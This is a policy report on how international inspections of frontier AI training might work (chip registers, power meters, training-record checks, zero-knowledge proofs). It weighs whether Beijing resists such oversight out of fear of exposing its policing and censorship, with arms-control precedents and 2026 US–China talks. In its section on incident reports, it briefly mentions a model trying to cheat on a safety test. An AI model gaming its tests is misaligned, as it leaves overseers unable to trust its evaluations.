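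It also matters who the inspectors are. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an international body's staff in nearly half of cases. If a deal between Washington and Beijing followed the usual pattern, any inspectors in Shanghai would be American. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an international body that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. It would monitor patterns of cloud use, which could reveal more about an operator's customers than a visit to its servers.

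Still, a visitor counting chips could notice racks reserved for the city's police, or soldiers at the gate. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres apart from sensitive military sites and other kinds of computing. The Shanghai company could openly separate its police work in the same way. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips working for months, and 125 chips fall far short of that. Scher and Thiergart are less sure that an agreement could ignore small sites, because better training methods may make such sites useful for large training runs.

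### Training records and tests

Inspectors could confirm the declared run by repeating parts of it. The operator would supply the training data, code, settings and copies of the model saved at different stages. A data centre trusted by both sides would then re-run random stretches and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart say this method can verify practically every property of a training run. It would also expose nearly all of the developer's secrets if people, rather than a sealed machine, examined the records.

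Re-running the training would not explain the leftover computation. Inspectors could apply the same method to inference, but then the operator would have to store users' inputs, including the police footage. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such data could include medical records or classified intelligence. They suggest storing it for only a few days, keeping a small random sample, or leaving it with the customer, who would submit it when asked. A Chinese police bureau seems unlikely to agree to the last option.

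Model evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can usefully help someone make a biological weapon. They don't show who else used the cluster. They would show censorship only if the tests included political questions, or if the operator had to report its own tests.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that developers could file verified reports on each training run, covering computing power, the amount of data, model size, and the date and result of every evaluation. Chinese law requires developers to run political tests, so a complete list of evaluations would include those tests. However, the proposal also allows shorter reports that disclose less.

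### Incident reports and interviews

Other governments would learn from incident reports about misuse, security breaches or models behaving unexpectedly. Scher and Thiergart think such reports could build trust without revealing highly sensitive information. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an incident. A report that a model had tried to cheat on a safety test would contain nothing about policing. But if someone stole data from the Shanghai cluster, an honest report might have to include the fact that some of it belonged to the police.

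Staff interviews are the hardest method to contain. An engineer who helped to train the language model may also know which police bureau uses the pods next door, and could reveal it in an interview. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow list of agreed questions and let the operator learn from its employees whether interviewers had pressed for more. Large projects involve many potential witnesses; Google DeepMind's paper on its first Gemini models listed 1,254 contributors.

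*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) goes further, because a ban on certain research is harder to check than a limit on computing. Its 28 mechanisms include auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, software that monitors employees' devices, and search warrants for files and computers. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Any of these could accidentally reveal police or military contracts. They are meant for a much more ambitious agreement than a limit on large training runs, but a government deciding whether to accept that limit may well wonder whether the more ambitious agreement comes next.

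### What a Chinese developer's files contain

China already examines its developers' models, and the filings are politically sensitive. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to file details of any algorithm that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to carry out security assessments. The 2023 rules on generative AI extended this system to chatbots and similar services. Providers covered by the filing rules must complete the procedures before launch, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those that had not been filed. The 2023 rules cover only services for the public, so a model built just for police officers would fall outside them.

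*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024, sets out what the assessment involves. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including unfair competition and incitement to subvert state power. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. At least 500 more questions, some about China's political system, test whether the model refuses too often, and its refusal rate on these may not exceed 5 per cent. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

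The rules and percentages are public, but developers' actual questions and their exchanges with officials generally are not. A full review of training records would probably uncover many of the questions and the examples used to teach the model what to refuse. An inspector could then see what a company thought the authorities wanted, including where it had been stricter than the law required.

The agencies that oversee AI in China make it hard to separate safety from censorship. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Cyberspace Administration's filing system as the main clearance procedure for generative AI. Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the agency, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The Ministry of Public Security supervises companies' network security, the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence risks, and the industry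 ministry works on technical standards. No Chinese agency has clear authority to evaluate the dangers of frontier models. Foreign inspectors who asked how China had tested a model could therefore end up dealing with Chinese censors.

Oversight could also reveal companies' links to the military. Asia Society reports that since 2018 China's armed forces have had groups in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. Inspectors could learn of such contacts from a company's correspondence or staff, but not from metering its power use.

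### Designs that limit what inspectors see

Much of the research on verification aims to prevent this kind of accidental disclosure. In one design, the inspectors' software examines the operator's data inside a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard, and only a short result comes out, perhaps a pass or a fail. Another uses security features inside the chips to ensure that they run only a program both sides have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer.

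Cryptography allows a stricter version. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes a "zero-knowledge" check, in which the inspector learns only that a claim about hidden data is true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The proof hides the training examples and shows only short identifying codes, some totals, and whether the developer followed an agreed data policy. A Chinese company could use such a proof to show that it had trained a model only on permitted material, without revealing its refusal examples.

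These proofs take a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural starting point because it changes only a small add-on and leaves the large underlying model fixed. The paper also describes proofs that take less computation and establish one property of a training run instead of every step. These may suit an international agreement better.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggested a simpler division for military machines such as drones. Inspectors would examine only the parts that matter to the treaty, like the system that fires a weapon. They would leave the other parts closed and assume that any of them might contain AI. In Shanghai, they would have to assume that closed police servers might be training a model unless something else ruled it out. Slow network links could rule it out without anyone reading the police software, provided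 the links could still carry the video.

Even a yes-or-no answer can embarrass a developer, for example if the question is whether its model refuses to discuss the camps in Xinjiang. Testers have good reason to keep their questions secret, since a developer who knew them could prepare the model, but then the developer can't be sure what the test is about. Baker and colleagues say that the same machinery could check many different rules, including norms on individual rights and truthfulness for widely used models. The hardware would run political tests too, so keeping them out would depend on the text of the agreement and China's right to approve the testing program.

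The least intrusive designs are also the least ready. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology, so an agreement reached soon would depend more on visits, interviews and inspectors reading code than one reached in five years. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something ambiguous should first ask for clarification, then investigate that site or activity more intensively. If the Shanghai company explained everything except its police work, inspectors would therefore look more closely at that work.

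### What would be new

Critics can learn much of what they want to know about Chinese AI without inspectors. Outsiders already test open-weight Chinese models for censorship and read police tenders, and satellites can photograph large data centres. An evaluation under an international agreement would add little, except about models that Chinese companies keep closed.

Training records and interviews could reveal things that outsiders now learn only through leaks: the political test questions, the examples that teach a model to refuse, officials' instructions, and which security agencies share a company's computers. An agreement on large training runs does not need this information. Whether inspectors got it anyway would depend on how mature the technology was, how strict the limits were, and how much of the police work had moved to separate machines.

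Even under the narrowest agreement, China would have to disclose, at least to the inspectorate, how many advanced chips it has, roughly where they are, and whether anyone is using them for a very large training run. That information matters mostly to military planners, competitors and the officials who enforce export controls. It reveals almost nothing about how the police treat people in Xinjiang, though a register of owners would list any police or military body that owns a large cluster.

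## Whether Beijing fears that oversight would open its domestic AI governance to scrutiny

Beijing calls for international rules on AI but has not said who should check whether countries follow them. It has not refused inspections of frontier training, because no government is known to have offered it a detailed plan for them. Outsiders have to infer its motives from what its officials say, how it has treated inspectors in other fields, and its first talks with Washington about AI safety.

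### Five possible motives

Beijing may oppose outside inspections because it fears what they would reveal about AI in China, but there are at least four other possible explanations. It may fear spying, especially in data centres that also serve the armed forces. It may think that limits on AI training would keep China behind the United States. It may defend its sovereignty out of habit, whatever the subject. Or it may lack an agency that can negotiate and host inspections.

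Each motive should lead Beijing to resist different checks.

| If Beijing mainly | It should resist | It should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Fears exposure of policing and censorship | Reviews of training data, political test questions and customer records; staff interviews | Chip counts, power meters, sealed tests with agreed questions |
| Fears spying and the loss of military secrets | American inspectors, site visits, registers of where chips are | Sealed equipment or neutral staff, away from military sites |
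| Fears being held behind the United States | Limits on training, however discreet the checks | Incident reports and safety tests, or stricter checks in return for chips |
| Guards sovereignty out of habit | Anything compulsory or run by a Western bloc | The same checks under a UN treaty that it had joined |
| Lacks capable agencies | Little on principle | Most things, slowly and vaguely |

Asking Beijing for a register of chips would be a useful test of its motives. A government that feared only scrutiny of its domestic AI governance could hand the register over fairly calmly, though its armed forces would object. That government would be more reluctant to share the political questions developers use to test their models, while the armed forces would have less reason to object because the questions have little military value.

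Different offices can also have different motives. The Cyberspace Administration wants to protect its censorship files and the military its secrets, while the industry ministry wants Chinese companies to catch up. Foreigners negotiating with Beijing might hear all three objections presented as concerns about sovereignty.

### What officials and scholars have said

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly, in Chinese or English, that AI inspections would invite criticism of human rights in China, or that checking frontier training would be interference in China's internal affairs. This silence proves little, because a government that feared exposure would be unlikely to say so. Still, Chinese spokesmen use the word "interference" freely, and they had several opportunities in 2026 to apply it to AI inspections.

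The fullest recent official statement on inspections is the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. Its position on verification depends on the weapon. It supports an "effective verification mechanism" for the treaty against biological weapons, which has none, and an internationally verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear bombs. On nuclear arsenals, it says each country should decide for itself what to disclose, and that openness about intentions is more useful than openness about numbers. On military AI, it calls for human control of weapons and a broadly agreed international framework but does not mention verification. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* says the lack of operational detail and verification commitments limits the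 white paper's practical value.

One sentence in the white paper comes close to connecting technology rules with sanctions. It warns that rules written by blocs of countries for space, cyberspace and AI cannot replace universal norms, "still less serve as an excuse for sanctioning and suppressing other nations". The growth of the Entity List since 2019 may have prompted this warning. But the complaint is about who writes the rules, not about inspectors, and it does not mention human rights.

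The white paper's references to interference concern foreigners using technology to cause trouble. It objects to commercial space companies intervening in other countries' internal affairs. Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University, connects that passage to Starlink, the American satellite internet service, and its role in Ukraine and in protests in Iran (Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). Starlink can carry information past a government's censors, so the passage expresses a fear that a communications network, rather than inspectors, would weaken Beijing's control at home.

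In August 2026, the foreign ministry invoked sovereignty in a different way. Washington reportedly planned to tell members of an American-led AI partnership that they could not also belong to rival groups. Ministry spokesman Lin Jian asked for respect for all countries' "digital sovereignty" and defended their right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

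Chinese scholars have said more about verification. Li Yan is an analyst at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In a collection from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), Li proposes international "red lines" for dangers such as mass casualties or the collapse of critical infrastructure. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to stop work at once and a third party would begin verification. Li does not say who the third party would be or how anyone would know that a model had crossed a line. Even so, an analyst at a think tank with these ties would be unlikely to publish the idea if outside verification were taboo in Beijing.

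Li also lists social credit systems and the limits of data use among the ethical questions on which cultures disagree. A Chinese negotiator could use that argument to keep domestic AI policy out of an agreement while accepting checks on catastrophic risks. But Li presents these disagreements as an obstacle to common ethical rules, not as an objection to inspectors.

In the same collection, Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China describes a dispute that did involve human rights. In July 2024 the UN was close to adopting the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital policy with a chapter on AI. Under a "silence procedure", the text would pass unless a government objected within 72 hours. Australia and others objected to passages on data and AI. After a revision, the Group of 77 developing countries and China objected, partly because they thought the human rights language was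 too broad. Negotiators removed some of that language, and the UN adopted the compact that September.

The episode shows that Beijing was one of many governments unwilling to accept too much human rights language in AI diplomacy. But it was objecting to the wording of a declaration that involved no inspections. Two years earlier, China had warned in its own paper on AI ethics that misuse of the technology could "violate human rights and fundamental freedoms", a passage Xu quotes.

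Beijing's penalties on people who gathered facts about Xinjiang are the strongest indirect evidence that it fears exposure. The dispute over the compact is weaker evidence but concerns AI more directly. The white paper's remark about sanctions fits a fear of American pressure at least as well as a fear of exposure. General appeals to sovereignty are the weakest evidence.

### Inspections that China has accepted and refused

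China says it has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had made 701 by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian factories. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the total at more than 726 by July 2025. Much of the number is due to China's huge chemical industry, which has more declared factories than any other country's. China also has many shells that Japanese troops abandoned in the Second World War. In the white paper, Beijing asks for stricter international verification of their destruction, for which Japan is responsible.

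Routine chemical inspections are intrusive but predictable. At most civilian plants, inspectors give five days' notice, stay no more than 24 hours and look for signs of a short list of prohibited activities. The convention also allows any party to demand a sudden inspection of a site it suspects. No party has ever demanded one, so nobody has tested how China would respond to an accusation.

Nuclear safeguards are less strict for China than for most countries. They are meant to stop states without nuclear weapons from diverting material into bombs, and recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept them. China has nevertheless offered some civilian plants for inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1989. In 2002 it became the first recognised nuclear power to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. But China chooses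 which plants to offer, and military sites are excluded.

Beijing guards its nuclear arsenal much more closely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* points out that giving up this long-standing secrecy could signal a move away from a defensive posture. A country with a small arsenal has reason to hide it, because an enemy that knew where every missile was might try to destroy them all at once. The same logic could apply to a country with fewer advanced chips than its rival.

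China has also suspected that inspections would serve American intelligence. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials searched it with American experts present and found none, but Washington declined to apologise. Three years later, in negotiations on a nuclear test ban, China objected to inspections triggered by other countries' spying. It secured a rule requiring 30 votes on a 51-member council to approve an inspection, four more than a simple majority.

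Some of this resistance has proved negotiable. At the 2022 review of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, China opposed language on transparency and reporting about arsenals but "let go" of its objection on the penultimate day, the conference president recalled in Meier and Staack's *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (2022). Russia then blocked the final document. The 2019 study *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* traces the wider disagreement between Beijing and Washington to different ideas of what makes countries safe. Beijing has put more faith in declarations and self-restraint, while Washington has wanted numerical limits and detailed checks.

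The dispute over audits of Chinese companies is a less familiar precedent. For more than a decade Beijing refused to let the US audit regulator examine auditors' files on Chinese companies listed in New York, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to expel the companies from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave New York, which put some of the most sensitive files out of the regulator's reach. Two weeks later Beijing signed an agreement allowing inspections. American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the regulator announced that it had obtained complete access. China thus accepted inspectors from its main rival, but only under a serious financial threat.

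Beijing accepted a World Health Organization (WHO) inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 but rejected the plan for its second phase. In early 2021 an international team spent four weeks in Wuhan, two of them in quarantine. The team and its Chinese partners called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director said it was too early to rule one out and complained about access to raw data. That July he proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories in the area. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, rejected the plan as arrogant towards science and said the search should move to other countries.

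Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, visited Xinjiang in May 2022 after almost four years of negotiation. China's foreign ministry wanted a friendly visit for exchange and cooperation, not an investigation. Bachelet saw a prison and a former training centre in Kashgar, but officials accompanied her in the region, and she could not speak to detained Uyghurs or their families.

### Subject, reciprocity or intrusiveness

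The table compares the main cases on the features that might explain China's decisions.

| Case | Could findings embarrass the government? | Did others face similar checks? | Did China know the limits beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical sites | Yes, if inspectors found a weapons programme | Yes, every party | Yes | Accepted |
| Civilian nuclear plants | Somewhat | Yes, other nuclear powers | Yes | Accepted |
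| Auditors' files | Somewhat | Yes, auditors in many countries | Yes | Accepted under pressure |
| WHO study, second phase | Yes | Mostly no | No | Refused |
| Visit to Xinjiang | Yes | Yes, though terms varied | Yes, after long negotiation | Accepted with tight restrictions |

The subject of a visit matters, since Beijing controlled the Xinjiang visit far more closely than a visit to a fertiliser plant. But sensitivity about human rights does not explain every case. The origin of a virus is not a human rights issue, and China let a UN torture expert into Urumqi in 2005. Potential blame may explain Beijing's response better, since an accident in a Wuhan laboratory would have made the government answerable for a worldwide disaster.

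Reciprocity helps explain why China accepts chemical inspections, because American factories receive them too. It explains the audit agreement less well, because Chinese regulators got no comparable role inside American accounting firms. Intrusiveness alone does not explain well which oversight China accepts either, since chemical inspectors can take samples and read plant records, which is more than Bachelet could do in Kashgar.

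A desire to control the scope of inspections fits China's record best. China has generally accepted inspectors when it knew in advance where they could go and what they could conclude. It refused when the WHO sought to extend a completed study to include laboratory audits. This pattern could reflect fear of exposure, fear of spies, or ordinary caution about open-ended commitments, and five cases are too few to rule out a combination of motives.

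The record suggests that Beijing would more readily accept AI oversight that covered a fixed list of data centres, used standard equipment and applied the same rules in Texas as in Guizhou. Checking declared uses of chips would resemble the routine chemical inspections in China. Searching for secret data centres would resemble surprise inspections, which nobody has tried, and Beijing would probably resist it whatever the buildings contained.

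The timing also suggests that sanctions over Xinjiang did not turn Beijing against inspections in general. Chemical inspectors kept visiting China after 2019. China submitted a paper on improving chemical industry verification in April 2023, and it signed the audit agreement in the same month that the UN human rights office published its assessment of Xinjiang.

### Conversations in Shanghai

Graylin's July 2026 interviews at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference are the best recent evidence of what people in the Chinese AI industry think about safety. According to Graylin and colleagues, people close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid much less attention to chemical or biological misuse. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from companies' priorities, though some safety institutes had begun to take an interest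 in it.

That gives the regulators a reason to fear inspections, because their safety files would largely document censorship. But Graylin also reports that sceptics suspect Beijing might use safety cooperation to win acceptance abroad for its rules on content. If that is its aim, Beijing would want to show off its system.

Several people Graylin met suggested, without prompting, an international standard for evaluating AI safety, modelled on the nuclear agency and perhaps linked to the UN. Graylin considered this the most concrete multilateral opening of the trip. Their interest is some evidence against a general fear of scrutiny, but a testing standard is much less intrusive than on-site inspection, and nobody knows whether the people who liked the idea could commit a ministry to it.

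Another problem for inspections is that even a Chinese company that had never sold software to the police would have good reason to hide where it trained its models. Practitioners said in the interviews that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, so Chinese developers still did most of their frontier training on advanced Nvidia-class hardware abroad, through offshore partners. If a company declared the location honestly, it could lead American officials to the data centre. Washington has since tightened its rules on remote access to such hardware.

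Oversight of AI training is also less likely to expose China's domestic policing when the training happens offshore. Inspectors at a rented cluster in Southeast Asia would be unlikely to come across a Chinese city's camera network. The host country could admit them under its own laws, and Beijing would be less able to stop them.

### The talks with Washington

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society says this was mainly because it was staffed by general diplomats and security officials rather than by institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

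The US and China both still have gaps in their oversight of frontier AI models. The US Commerce Department has skilled model testers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but they cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head after four days in the job. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

A lack of suitable agencies is a good explanation for Beijing's vagueness about verification, but it would not explain a lasting refusal, because China can create agencies when it wants to. For example, it set up a national authority and regular meetings between ministries to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention.

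The talks resumed on 20 September 2026, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security, and kept chip controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

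Xi and Trump ended their Washington summit that week without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). But by 26 September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Three days later, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the official dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

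Beijing's quick acceptance shows that it is willing, at least in principle, to share some information about AI failures. It reveals little about Beijing's motive, because each government would presumably decide for itself what to report. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Straits Times that the mechanism did not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they shared some vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A government with any of the five motives could therefore accept it easily.

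A channel also works only if the other side answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing could likewise suspend AI talks over a dispute unrelated to AI.

The next stage of the US-China talks may reveal more about whether Beijing fears such scrutiny. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If the talks turn to comparing the two countries' testing, Chinese officials will have to decide whether to discuss the political tests that developers must run, leave them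 out or refuse the comparison. A week later Bessent still expected talks that month, but the governments had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or how serious an incident had to be to trigger a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

### Replies to Amodei and to Britain

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. He also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States and the world. Asked about the calls from Amodei and other technology leaders, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).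 The next day Guo was milder, saying China took AI's risks seriously.

Neither reply was about verification. Amodei raised it at the UN Security Council on 23 September, when he proposed systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. He also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke at the same meeting, but Chinese summaries of Fu's speech include no response to the idea.

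Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) described the proposal in neutral terms, alongside suggestions from other speakers. Xinhua, the state news agency, rarely reports on foreign investigations of Xinjiang so neutrally. The difference is a small sign that Beijing does not yet regard AI verification as an attack, though editors may have reported the proposal calmly because it was only a businessman's suggestion.

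Britain made a more formal proposal on 30 November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, including independent checks and disclosure of incidents. Beijing had made no known public reply by 5 December, though five days is too short a time to infer much from that.

Relations were already poor. Earlier in November, Britain's cyber security agency had predicted that China would very probably use AI often for hacking by 2028. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning accused London of using an old complaint about cyberattacks to suppress China's AI development, and said this would damage Britain's credibility in AI safety cooperation (Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026)). Mao wanted the UN to write new rules on AI-related cyber risks,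 but Burnham's plan would start in the G20, where China is a member and Britain will set the agenda. Beijing can therefore object to the plan without mentioning Xinjiang or censorship.

### Whether Beijing wants an agreement in order to cheat

Some American hawks think Beijing is far too eager for AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give two reasons in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. The first is that American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. The second is that China would gain from slowing everyone else while it sped up, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They compare the danger to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

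Enforcement is asymmetric, because a Chinese engineer who discovered a secret training run could not count on a court or a newspaper for protection. Washington also has concerns about China's record under existing treaties. The State Department has said that it cannot certify China's compliance with the chemical weapons convention, because of concerns about research on pharmaceutical agents and toxins. Hundreds of inspections at declared plants would not necessarily settle those concerns.

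The rest of the argument is weaker. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time, models and engineers cannot be inspected or capped, but they also want Washington to control chips, cloud access and hardware that has already left the country. If American officials can trace enough chips to deny them to China, inspectors should be able to count at least some of those chips. The chips and electricity for a secret training run would also be harder to hide than a computer file.

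Beijing also hasn't behaved as if it wanted to trap the Americans in a slowdown. Guo responded to the September calls for a slowdown by complaining about fear-mongering. Lim and Kok write that Beijing has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up. A strict cap that both sides obeyed would tend to preserve the American lead, so a Chinese government that expected to be caught cheating would have good reason to dislike it.

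If Beijing ever refused a thorough inspection, the refusal alone could not show whether it planned to cheat or feared exposure, because either motive would lead a government to resist. The parts of the inspection it resisted would be more revealing. A government that planned to cheat would want to keep inspectors away from large chip clusters, whereas one worried about exposing its police work could let them count those chips but not see police files.

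### Washington's own objections

The United States also refuses outside control of its AI. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. A few hours later, with Trump beside him, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, so Trump's description of Beijing's view was at best incomplete. Trump's treasury secretary had also just proposed an alert system to the Chinese.

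The United States resisted outside inspectors long before AI became an issue. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty, arguing that the protocol would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. The American law implementing the chemical weapons convention lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In November 2005, a few days before he flew to China, the UN's expert on torture, Manfred Nowak, called off a visit to Guantánamo Bay because the United States would not let him interview detainees in private.

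The United States' fear for its secrets, confidence in its own institutions and dislike of foreign authority are enough to explain its refusals, without supposing that it was hiding police software. China may have an additional motive, given how it uses AI at home, but its reluctance alone cannot establish this.

Other countries worry that safety rules could limit their access to technology. Pakistan, a member of the Chinese-led AI organisation WAICO, fears being left without chips, and warned at the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Beijing makes the same complaint, and Roytburg reports that easing American chip controls was among Xi's main requests in Washington.

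### Offers that would separate the motives

A few concrete offers could reveal more about Beijing's motives than more speeches would. Washington could propose sealed power meters in large American and Chinese data centres, with no site visits and no access to software. If Beijing refused, fear of exposing its policing would be a poor explanation, because power readings could not show whether a data centre was running face recognition or a chatbot. Fear of revealing its computing capacity, or of accepting a limit on it, would fit better.

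Another offer could cover safety tests for biological and cyber misuse, with a clause excluding political questions and giving China a veto over the test program. If Beijing accepted these tests after refusing broader ones, fear of exposure would look like a real part of its objection. Similarly, if it rejected American inspectors but accepted neutral ones with the same access, it would probably be more worried about spying than about what inspectors might see of its police.

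Access to chips would be the largest concession Washington could offer. If Beijing agreed to intrusive inspections as soon as Washington eased its export controls, its earlier talk of sovereignty would look more like bargaining than fear. But to find this out, American officials would have to let China buy the hardware they have tried for four years to withhold. An offer on testing would be a much smaller concession, and the two governments have already put the assessment of models before release on their agenda.
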